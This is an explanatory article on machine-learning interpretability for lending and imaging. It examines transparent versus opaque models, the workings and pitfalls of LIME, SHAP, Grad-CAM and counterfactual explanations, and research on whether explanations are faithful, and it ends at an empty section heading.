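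Rudin attributes such results to there being many models of similar accuracy, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. This effect can make a loan decision arbitrary, but Rudin also sees an opportunity in it, because a large and varied set of accurate models probably includes some simple ones. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) prove, under certain assumptions, that simpler models of similar accuracy exist. One important assumption is that simple functions can approximate the complex ones closely enough.

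Noise in the data makes this more likely, according to Rudin's 2025 paper. When chance affects the outcome, as when a careful borrower loses a job, complex models fit random patterns in the training data and do worse on new cases. Analysts therefore have to use simpler models, and more of those perform about equally well.

Rudin acknowledges, however, that enormously complex networks dominate work on images and language. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so little noise cancels out the advantages of a complex model. In 2018 she proposed a partial solution for images, a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of training examples. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. These networks were about as accurate as the networks they were based on, but unreadable layers still determine what counts as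 a resemblance, so people can follow only the last steps.

Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems with tabular data, and cannot do so. Recent results make this claim harder to defend. Tabular foundation models lead the October 2026 rankings in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which cover 142 datasets. Developers train these neural networks in advance, often on artificial tables. Given past cases with known outcomes, the networks predict new ones without further training.

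*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) ranks models with the Elo system from chess, in which a 400-point lead means that a model should win about 91 percent of comparisons. On the 98 classification datasets, the best foundation model scored 1,405 and the best linear model 949, which implies that the foundation model would win about 93 percent of the time. Elo counts narrow and wide wins equally, but the margins were also substantial. On average, the linear model was 31 percent behind the best method for each dataset, and the foundation model was 10 percent behind.

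Rudin considers linear models too simple for most problems and recommends additive models and optimized trees, but this ranking of 41 methods includes neither. The ranking also does not show that opacity itself improves predictions, since random forests, which are opaque, were only 13 points ahead of the linear model.

When researchers did include an additive model, the results depended on the problem. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested a modern one, the explainable boosting machine, against nine alternatives. The boosting machine scored 0.8430, compared with 0.8440 for a foundation model and 0.8439 for boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. It processed data on 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the foundation model needed more than 19 minutes. But *Enhancing AI Interpretability with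 Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many features acting together.

*XNNTab* (2025) reports scores between 0 and 1 for several standard models on seven datasets, and the gap between logistic regression and boosted trees varies widely. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and boosted trees 0.716. On another, they scored 0.476 and 0.942. A single decision tree scored 0.844 on that second dataset, which closed most of the gap but still fell well short of boosted trees.

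A bank also cannot easily tell in advance which transparent model to choose. Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for a short formula usually did best at predicting a quantity. For choosing between two classes, such as default and repayment, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of the data did not reliably predict which method would do best.

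The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule about whether transparent models are less accurate. On credit data like FICO's, they seem to lose little or no accuracy, but on some other tables they lose a great deal. The bank can only find out by training both kinds of model on its own data and comparing them, as Rudin's weaker policy would require.

### What happened when people could read the model

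Rudin's argument also assumes that being able to read a model helps people use it well. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. They estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people were randomly assigned to five groups. One group had no model. The other four had a model that used either two features or all eight, and saw either its weights or only its output. The researchers chose the apartments and built the models so that, with one exception, everyone saw the same predictions for the same apartments. Any difference between the groups had to come from how the model was presented.

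After ten practice apartments, participants went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its output. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, but on ordinary apartments they did not follow its predictions any more closely. Participants in every group would have been more accurate, on average, if they had accepted the model's price.

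The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a large mistake by the model. The model added 350,000 dollars for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it added 1.05 million dollars for the bathrooms in an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this excessive price less than people who could not. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model made the smallest errors, and people who saw the weights made larger errors than those who saw a black-box model.

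A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave very similar results. But in the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices themselves before they learned that there was a model, and those who later saw its weights corrected its mistakes as well as the others did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted participants from the unusual apartments, and that making their own estimates first had drawn their attention back to those apartments.

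They examined this in a fourth experiment with 800 people, half of whom saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again did worse without the warning, but the researchers found no significant difference between the groups when the warning was shown. This is consistent with information overload, though the experiments did not measure what participants paid attention to. The disadvantage appeared even though the fourth experiment left out the guessing step, which counts against the explanation that people became attached to the model's price because they could work it out in advance.

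These results show that people who can read a model cannot necessarily check its predictions. Reading the weights let participants work out what the model would predict. To check the prediction, they also had to notice that the apartment was unusual and have an idea of its price independent of the model. A person who multiplies three bathrooms by 350,000 dollars has reproduced the model's mistake, and still has to ask whether anyone would pay that much for a one-bedroom apartment. The two measures that removed the disadvantage, a warning about unusual cases and an estimate made beforehand, can also be used with opaque models.

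Readable models can still help researchers find errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the unusual apartments because they could see from the weights that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. Like the pneumonia researchers, they had time to look for weaknesses in the whole model. Their participants were laypeople who used one linear model for one task. A trained loan officer might do better with a scorecard, but a bank should test that before relying on it.

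### Taking large networks apart

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to make opaque networks readable after training by examining a network's internal signals to work out what algorithm its weights carry out. Feature scores and similar explanations usually relate a model's outputs to its inputs, whereas these researchers study the steps in between. If they succeeded completely, Rudin's choice between transparency and the accuracy of large networks would disappear.

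Some recent work examines the same tabular foundation models that lead the accuracy rankings. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) analyzes TabPFN, one of the best known, and finds evidence of structured internal algorithms. It also describes current understanding of how such models make predictions as very limited. Biloš and colleagues (2026) compared several designs in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, the models make predictions by a simple procedure based on similarity, and many of the later layers contribute little.

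In lending, this would mean that the network compares the applicant with past borrowers and gives more weight to the outcomes of similar ones. This description is far clearer than a list of weights, but it covers only part of the computation. In the network that Cheng and colleagues built, earlier layers condense everything known about a borrower into a set of numbers, and later layers compare these sets. The description does not explain why the earlier layers gave two particular borrowers similar numbers, and a refusal may depend on that.

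By Lipton's standards, the network is now somewhat more decomposable, because some of its parts have a known function. It is no more simulatable, because nobody can work through its calculations by hand. These networks are also much smaller than the language models many people now consult for advice, so the same kind of analysis would have far more to cover in those models.

So far, the findings have been most useful to people who build and test models. Cheng and colleagues used the similarity result to decide which parts of their network to redesign. They kept the later layers unchanged and improved the earlier ones and the artificial training data. The better data alone raised the network's rating by 228 points on tasks that involve predicting a quantity. Biloš and colleagues also measured how well TabPFN withstood deliberately corrupted data, which matters to anyone responsible for security.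 Across 49 datasets, the most damaging form of poisoning they report lowered its average score from 0.854 to 0.828.

A loan officer would need something more specific, such as software that lists the past borrowers who most influenced a prediction and shows whether they repaid. The officer could then judge whether those borrowers resembled the applicant, and might notice that the network had matched an applicant who had missed one payment with people who had missed two.

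## How explanations are computed for models nobody can read

A bank can also study an opaque model by changing its inputs and recording how the output changes. Most post-hoc explanations come from such experiments. The main methods change the inputs in different ways, so their explanations of the same loan refusal answer different questions. Each method also depends on settings that the loan officer usually doesn't see, and a different but equally reasonable setting can sometimes reverse the explanation.

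### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) finds a simple formula that approximates the model for cases similar to the one being explained. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it on the assumption that a model too complex to describe as a whole may still behave almost linearly among similar cases.

For a loan application, the software first makes up several thousand artificial applicants and runs the bank's model on each of them. It then gives each artificial applicant a weight, which is larger the more that applicant resembles the real one. Finally, it fits a linear model with only a few features to the weighted predictions. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME chooses

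ξ(x) = the g in G that minimizes L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the real applicant, f is the bank's model, and g is a candidate from the set G of simple models. Each z is an artificial applicant, and z′ is the same applicant in the simplified form that g uses. L is the sum of the squared differences between the two models' predictions, each weighted by πₓ(z), the closeness of z to x. Closeness depends on a distance D and a width σ, which sets the size of the neighborhood. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, though in practice the user sets a maximum number of features.

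The same procedure works for text if the software deletes words at random. An online textbook chapter, *LIME*, explains why a spam filter gave the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a 99 percent probability of being spam. Every altered version shown scored 99 percent with "channel!" and 17 percent without it, so that word received a large coefficient. For pictures, the software grays out patches.

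Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94 percent accuracy. The explanation showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. They also described cases that LIME cannot explain. For instance, graying out patches of a photograph cannot show that a model labels it "retro" because of its sepia tone.

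The choice of width σ can reverse an explanation. Suppose a model predicts a 40 percent risk of default for an applicant who owes 20,000 dollars. For otherwise identical applicants, it predicts 20 percent with no debt, 45 percent at 10,000 dollars, 35 percent at 30,000 and 80 percent at 40,000. If LIME fits a line to these five points with a width of 7,500 dollars, every extra 10,000 dollars of debt appears to lower the risk by about 5 percentage points. With a width of 30,000 dollars, it appears to raise the risk by about 10 points. A loan officer would see only the line for whichever width was chosen.

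For tabular data, LIME's software sets the neighborhood width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, a default that *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) also reports. The textbook chapter finds no justification for the 0.75 and offers no good way to choose a better value. Making the neighborhood very small does not help either. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) used three widths to explain the same prediction about a wine. At 0.1, every coefficient was zero because nearly all the weight fell on the wine itself, leaving almost nothing to compare it with. Increasing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features.

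LIME's other defaults are just as hard to see. For tabular data, it draws its artificial cases around the average of the training data instead of around the applicant. It also draws each feature separately, so it can produce a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and the model's prediction for that impossible person helps determine the explanation. Because the draws are random, a second run on the same applicant can give different coefficients.

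### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's coefficients do not have to add up to the prediction. Shapley values do, because they divide the difference between a prediction and a starting point among the features. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953, according to Hart's *Shapley Value* (2008), to evaluate the prospects of players in a game. When researchers apply them to a model, the features take the place of the players and the prediction takes the place of the winnings. The value of feature i is

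φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where M is the number of features and the sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's prediction when only the features in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in the prediction when feature i joins them. This change can depend on which features are already known. The first bracket therefore gives each set a weight, equal to the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

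Suppose a model predicts a default risk of 0.2 given neither the applicant's income nor debt, 0.4 given income alone, 0.3 given debt alone and 0.9 given both. The two features can be added in two orders, so each order has a weight of one half.

| Order | Added by income | Added by debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
| Debt first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
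| Average (Shapley value) | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The two values add up to 0.7, the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.9. On its own, income adds 0.2 and debt adds 0.1, which together would bring the risk only to 0.5. The remaining 0.4, which is most of the rise, appears only when the model has both features, and the formula splits it equally between them.

The officer cannot see this from the Shapley values. A different model might predict 0.2 with neither feature, 0.6 with income alone, 0.5 with debt alone and 0.9 with both. The features do not interact in this model, but its Shapley values are also 0.4 for income and 0.3 for debt. If the applicant's debt were unknown, the prediction would fall to 0.4 in the first model but only to 0.6 in the second.

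*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes SHAP interaction values, which show the interaction separately. In the first model, the values would be 0.2 for income, 0.1 for debt and 0.4 for the pair. This makes the explanation longer, since an application with 20 features has 190 pairs.

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) is the best-known way of computing these values for machine-learning models. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, presented it as a framework that covers six earlier methods, including LIME. An exact calculation needs v(S) for every set of features, and 20 features form 1,048,576 sets. Kernel SHAP, a version that works with any model, therefore takes a sample of the sets and fits a linear model to the predictions, much as LIME does. It replaces LIME's closeness weights with

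(M − 1) / [ (number of sets of size |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

With 20 features, a set of one feature has a weight of 0.05, while a set of ten has a weight of about one millionth. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression over all the sets, weighted this way, gives the Shapley values.

They also argued that Shapley values are the only ones with three desirable properties. The values add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) showed that these properties don't single out Shapley values. For a model that multiplies three features, adding them in one fixed order also has all three properties, but gives the last feature nearly all the credit. The proof can be repaired by restoring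 the symmetry requirement, which gives interchangeable features equal values.

Sundararajan and Najmi's broader objection is harder to address. The proof takes v(S) as given, but a lending model normally needs a value for every feature, including income. Someone has to decide how to represent an unknown income, and different choices lead to different Shapley values.

### The baseline and the missing features

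One option is to replace an unknown feature with its value in a reference case, called the baseline. The four predictions in the loan example could come from using a baseline applicant with typical income and typical debt, whose risk is 0.2. Changing only the income to the real applicant's raises the risk to 0.4, and changing only the debt raises it to 0.3. These same predictions give very different explanations if the bank chooses another baseline.

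| Baseline applicant | Baseline risk | Value for income | Value for debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical income, typical debt | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Same income as the real applicant, typical debt | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Typical income, same debt as the real applicant | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |

In the second row, replacing the applicant's income with the baseline income changes nothing, so debt gets the whole rise from 0.4 to 0.9. In the third row, income gets the whole rise. Each of the three results is correct for its own comparison, but an officer who saw only "income: 0" might conclude that the model had ignored income.

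A bank can have good reasons to use an unusual baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest giving the baseline the same age as a refused applicant, so that the explanation covers only what the applicant can change. The officer would need to know that the bank had done this.

SHAP's software usually averages over many reference cases. According to its documentation, it simulates a missing feature by replacing it with values from a "background dataset" that the user supplies. The result is called a marginal Shapley value. *shapr* (2025) notes that this method can combine one person's age with another's employment history and evaluate the model on someone who could not exist.

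Conditional Shapley values avoid such combinations. If only the applicant's income is known, they average the model's predictions over people with that income, whose debts may also be unusual. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values, but to make the calculation practical they assumed that features are independent, which gives the marginal version.

The marginal and conditional methods can give very different explanations. Suppose a model uses only debt and predicts a risk of 0.9 for people with high debt and 0.1 for everyone else. An eighth of all applicants have both high debt and low income, and the others have neither, so the average prediction is 0.2. The prediction for a high-debt applicant is therefore 0.7 above average. The marginal method attributes all of this to debt and none to income. The conditional method attributes 0.35 to each, because high debt and low income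 always occur together in these data, so knowing either one is enough to determine the prediction.

Researchers disagree about whether the marginal or the conditional version is better. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the conditional version can give credit to a feature the model never uses, which could lead a person checking for discrimination to wrongly conclude that the model used it. In their test, a linear model for diabetes ignored seven of its ten features, and the conditional version gave nonzero values to all seven. *InstaSHAP* (2025) argues for the conditional version because the marginal one overemphasizes the model's algebra at the expense of the statistical structure. The marginal version seems better for finding out what the model used, and the conditional version for finding out what can be inferred about its output from its inputs.

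Conditional values are also hard to estimate. If no other applicant has exactly the same income, debt or age, any one of these identifies the applicant, and a direct calculation from the records gives every feature an equal share. Analysts therefore have to treat people with similar values as matches, or estimate the missing information with another model. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tries the second approach.

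Other settings in SHAP's software also affect what the officer sees. By default, Kernel SHAP currently gives nonzero values to at most ten features, so the explanation for an application with 20 would contain at least ten zeros. It can also report results as log-odds, the scale on which the credit scorecard adds up its points. The values of 0.4 and 0.3 would then appear as about 2.0 and 1.6, and a reader could easily misunderstand them without the units.

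The way a bank records age can change the explanation of a model's prediction even when the prediction stays the same. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a model to predict from US census data whether people earned more than 50,000 dollars, then replaced each age with the midpoint of an age band without retraining the model. In one version, everyone under about 41 became 29. Across six versions, the predicted class changed for at most 5.8 percent of the 120 people examined. But for 45 to 94 percent, the class stayed the same while the SHAP value for age changed by more than it normally would between repeated runs.

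Banding the ages also changes the model's input, so these shifts are not solely SHAP errors. The ranking of features hardly changed. With LIME, the effect of the bands could be distinguished from ordinary variation between runs in only two of the six versions. LIME sorts every numerical feature into four bands by default, so Patel had to switch this off for the test.

### Saliency maps and Grad-CAM

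A picture may have hundreds of thousands of pixels, too many to switch on and off in every combination. Methods for image networks therefore often use the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. One backward pass through the layers can compute it for every pixel, using the same kind of calculation that adjusts the weights during training.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this to find the pixels to which a class score is most sensitive. If S_c(I) is the network's score for class c on image I, the brightness of the saliency map at pixel (i, j) is

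Mᵢⱼ = |∂S_c / ∂Iᵢⱼ|

For a color picture, the map uses the largest of the pixel's three values. Because the map shows the size of a value but not its sign, brightening a pixel marked by a bright spot could either raise or lower the score.

Sensitivity is also different from contribution. Suppose a simple model multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. A black pixel (brightness 0) with a weight of 5 adds nothing to the score, but it would be bright on the map because making it lighter would raise the score a lot.

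Saliency maps for different classes can look almost identical, even when the picture contains both a cat and a dog. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, developed a method that separates them better by looking for the regions that support a particular class. It uses one of the network's later layers, whose units each detect some visual pattern and record on a grid how strongly it appears in each place. Writing Aᵏ for the grid of pattern k, y_c for the class score and Z for the number of cells in the grid, Grad-CAM computes

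αₖ = (1 / Z) × Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y_c / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aᵏ)

The first line averages the gradient over the grid to find how much pattern k supports the class. The second multiplies each pattern's grid by its average, adds the results, and sets negative totals to zero. If the class "cat" has an average of 0.5 for pointed ears and −0.2 for a long muzzle, a cell with strengths of 4 for ears and 3 for muzzle gets 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 and lights up. A cell with strengths of 1 and 5 gets 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is set to zero and stays dark, so the viewer cannot distinguish evidence against a cat from no evidence.

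The map is also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, which the software enlarges and smooths to cover the picture. On a picture 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. A doctor could see from the map which part of a scan mattered, but not whether the network had responded to a small spot or to the tissue around it.

### Counterfactuals

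A refused applicant may care less about what produced the score than about what would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) turns this into a search for the smallest change to the input that gives the desired output. The search looks for an altered applicant x′ that minimizes

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d measures how far x′ is from the real applicant x. The software raises λ until the prediction is close enough to y′. For the distance, the paper suggests

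d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how much the feature normally varies between people. Dividing by it makes differences in dollars comparable with differences in years, and adding the absolute differences favors changing a few features over changing all of them slightly.

The search needs only the model's outputs, so the small credit scorecard can illustrate it. The applicant with two missed payments, debts of half a year's income and one year in the job had a 50 percent risk. Suppose the bank refuses anyone above 40 percent. The applicant could get below that with debts of 36 percent of a year's income, one fewer missed payment, or just over four more years in the job. The distance for each option is the size of the change divided by the median deviation for that feature. If the median deviations are 0.2 for the debt ratio, 1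 for missed payments and 3 for years in the job, the distances are 0.7, 1 and about 1.4, so the search selects the reduction in debt as the smallest change.

Suppose the bank instead measures the deviations among accepted borrowers, whose debt ratios vary less, and gets 0.1 for debt. The distance for debt doubles to 1.4, and the explanation becomes "with one fewer missed payment, you would have got the loan". If one of the missed payments was really someone else's, only this explanation points the applicant to the mistake.

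*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* shows the same problem with a network that predicts law students' first-year grades. One student had an earlier grade average of 3.7, an entrance exam score of 48 and an above-average prediction. The table lists the changes found using three distance measures to bring the prediction down to average.

| Distance measure | Grade average | Exam score |
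|---|---|---|
| Squared differences, unscaled | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared differences, scaled by each feature's spread | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Absolute differences, divided by MAD | 3.7 | 32.4 |

The unscaled measure produced an impossible negative grade average, because a change of five grade points counted as no larger than a change of five exam points. For both black students among the five examples, the counterfactuals also changed the student's race, which showed that the prediction depended on it. A counterfactual that does not change race does not show that race was irrelevant, because other changes, including a change of race, might also have altered the result.

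The formula treats features as if people could change them independently. But an applicant who takes a better-paid job also goes back to zero years in the job, which could cancel the benefit of the higher income. The paper accepts this limitation because realistic causal models are hard to build and independent changes are a sensible way to look for errors in the data. It recommends giving people several different counterfactuals instead of one.

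### Similar cases from the data

Other methods explain a decision by showing real cases. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) describe a loan officer who wants to validate a model's recommendation to approve Alice's loan. Their software includes ProtoDash, which can select past applicants who resemble Alice and whose loans were also approved. It chooses applicants who differ from one another and gives each a weight for importance. It can also select prototypes, a small group of cases that represents a whole dataset.

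Similarity again depends on a distance measure. Suppose an applicant earns 30,000 dollars and has missed two payments. One past borrower earned the same and missed none, while another earned 40,000 dollars and also missed two. In raw numbers, the first borrower is 2 away and the second is 10,000 away. If the bank divides incomes by 20,000 and leaves missed payments unchanged, the first is still 2 away but the second is only 0.5 away, so the officer sees the second borrower instead of the first.

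Even a good measure of similarity may not match the one the model uses. An officer could see past borrowers with the same income and age as the applicant, although the model treated them alike for another reason. Showing only approved applicants also hides any equally similar ones whom the bank refused. Unless the display includes repayment records, it shows only that the recommendation is consistent with earlier decisions, which may have been mistakes.

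### What each output literally states

Each of these outputs describes the model or its data, not whether the applicant will repay.

| Method | What its output states |
|---|---|
| LIME | Among artificial cases weighted by closeness to this one, this short linear formula came closest to the model's predictions. |
| SHAP | Averaged over every order of adding the features, this feature moved the prediction by this amount from the chosen baseline. |
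| Gradient saliency | A slight change to these pixels would change the class score more than the same change elsewhere. |
| Grad-CAM | In these regions, the network detected patterns that on average raise the score for this class. |
| Counterfactual | If these features had these other values and nothing else changed, the model would give the other decision, and the search found no closer change by the chosen distance. |
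| Similar cases | By the chosen measure, these are the past cases that most resemble this one. |

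## Whether an explanation describes what the model did

Researchers call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately describes what the model computed. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant because of the last digit of the postcode. An explanation that lists high debt and two missed payments would be plausible to most loan officers, but unfaithful because the model didn't refuse the applicant for those reasons. If a faithful explanation named the postcode digit, most officers would find it implausible and suspect a fault in the software.

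An officer can judge whether an explanation is plausible just by reading it, but judging whether it is faithful takes evidence about the model. Because the model is opaque, researchers have had to find indirect tests.

### Maps that hardly change when the weights are random

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested maps that are supposed to show which parts of a picture affected an image network's output. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back to the first. Once all the weights are random, the network has lost everything it learned, so a map that still looks the same cannot have depended on that learning.

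Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which gets sharper pictures by discarding negative values as it passes the gradient back through the layers, produced almost the same maps however much of the network the researchers destroyed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network on them. The network memorized more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as relevant. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same explanations as one trained on the real diagnoses, those explanations could not describe the connection between scans and diagnoses.

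Some methods gave mixed results. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank picture to the real one, then multiplies the result by the difference between the two pictures. When the researchers randomized the model's top layers, the ranking of the map's positive and negative values almost immediately stopped matching the original. Yet a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because the multiplication makes the map depend on the picture's own brightness. In a picture of a digit, for example, a black background pixel has a brightness of 0, so it gets 0 on the map whatever the gradient is, while the bright strokes show up with almost any gradient, including a random one.

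Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in a picture without using any model. The two looked very similar. People expect a network to recognize a bird by its outline, so they may accept a drawing of the outline as an explanation.

Later researchers found problems with the tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. Whether a method passes therefore depends partly on the data and the task. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) showed that maps made of random noise easily get high scores, because the noise is different every time. Failing the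 test is a good reason not to use a method to find faults in a similar model, but passing it is weak evidence of faithfulness.

### Different explanations of the same prediction

Loan data has no picture to inspect, and analysts often compare several explanation methods instead. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

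The data scientists did not mind if the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP measure different things. They cared about which features came out on top, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the output. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

If one method lists debt, missed payments and income as the top three features, and another lists debt, age and years in the job, their agreement is one third. The researchers used such measures on four real datasets, six explanation methods and eight models, and found frequent disagreement across all types of model and data.

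They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favorite method, or did not know what to do. One of the earlier interviewees described two explanations of a refused loan. A bankruptcy counted toward the refusal in one and against it in the other. The model and its prediction were the same in both cases, but the interviewee would have trusted the prediction only with the first explanation, because it was more plausible.

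LIME and SHAP can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. LIME describes how the model behaves among similar cases, while SHAP compares the applicant with a baseline, so debt can lower the predicted risk locally while raising it relative to the baseline. Software presents both numbers as the feature's "importance", which can mislead users. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. Analysts would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but explanations that agree can still be wrong.

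Some disagreement is unavoidable when features overlap. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete if the features are strongly correlated. Suppose income and rent carry nearly the same information, and a bank can train two equally accurate models, one relying more on income and the other more on rent. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and rent first for the other, but a stable ranking must stay the same if the bank retrains and gets the other model. A ranking can meet both requirements only by leaving the order of income and rent open, which makes it incomplete.

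This result does not prevent an analyst from ranking one model's features faithfully, but it means the ranking may be an accident of training. A finding such as "income matters more than rent" may not hold after the model is next updated. A sensible response is to give correlated features a joint score. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports this with a different proof, which shows that when features are correlated, scores for single features cannot represent even some very simple functions, whereas scores for groups of features can.

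### What an attribution cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that using attributions to predict what a model would do if a feature changed can be no better than guessing. People often use attributions this way. For example, if debt has a positive score for risk, they may conclude that paying off some debt would lower the predicted risk.

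For example, two models use only debt to predict the risk of default for an applicant who owes 20,000 dollars. The bank uses two reference borrowers as its baseline, one who owes nothing and one who owes 40,000 dollars.

| Debt | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 10% | 10% |
| 19,000 | 45% | 55% |
| 20,000 (applicant) | 50% | 50% |
| 21,000 | 55% | 45% |
| 40,000 (baseline) | 50% | 50% |

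The average baseline risk is 30 percent in both models, so SHAP gives debt a value of plus 20 percentage points in both. But if the applicant pays off 1,000 dollars, the risk falls in model A and rises in model B. Nobody can tell from the SHAP value which model the bank is using.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Complete here means that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average baseline prediction. Linear means that if the model only adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

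Suppose an analyst has some rule for deciding, from the attribution alone, whether risk rises or falls with debt near this applicant. Let the sensitivity be the rule's lowest chance of being right across all models where risk rises in a given way, and the specificity its lowest chance of being right across all models where it falls in a given way. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each. In the example, models A and B have the same attribution, so the rule must treat them alike. If it outputs "rises" 80 percent of the time, it is right about model A 80 percent of the time and about model B only 20 percent. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such a pair exists for any two kinds of local behavior one might want to distinguish.

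They need two assumptions. First, the feature must take a continuous range of values around the case, and the baseline must include some values within this range but outside the neighborhood in question. Second, the possible models must be flexible enough to behave in any given way near the case and follow straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but a linear model is not, because its slope is the same everywhere. For a linear model, the attribution therefore does reveal the direction of that slope.

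Because the theorem concerns the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on real networks, training ten on each of five tabular datasets and three sets of images. They tested whether attributions could show which direction to change a feature in, and whether the model was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

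In a study of cancer trials cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trials' survival results. By the theorem, even a value of zero does not guarantee that.

Analysts can avoid this problem in two ways. For a small enough change, the gradient gives the right answer by definition. For larger changes, they can rerun the model with different inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for a model whose slope has a known limit, about 20,000 runs are enough to determine whether it responds to small changes in ten features, with over 90 percent sensitivity and no false alarms. A loan officer who wants to know whether 1,000 dollars less debt would lower an applicant's predicted risk needs only one more run, with the debt reduced by that amount.

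### Features that help the model but say nothing about the outcome

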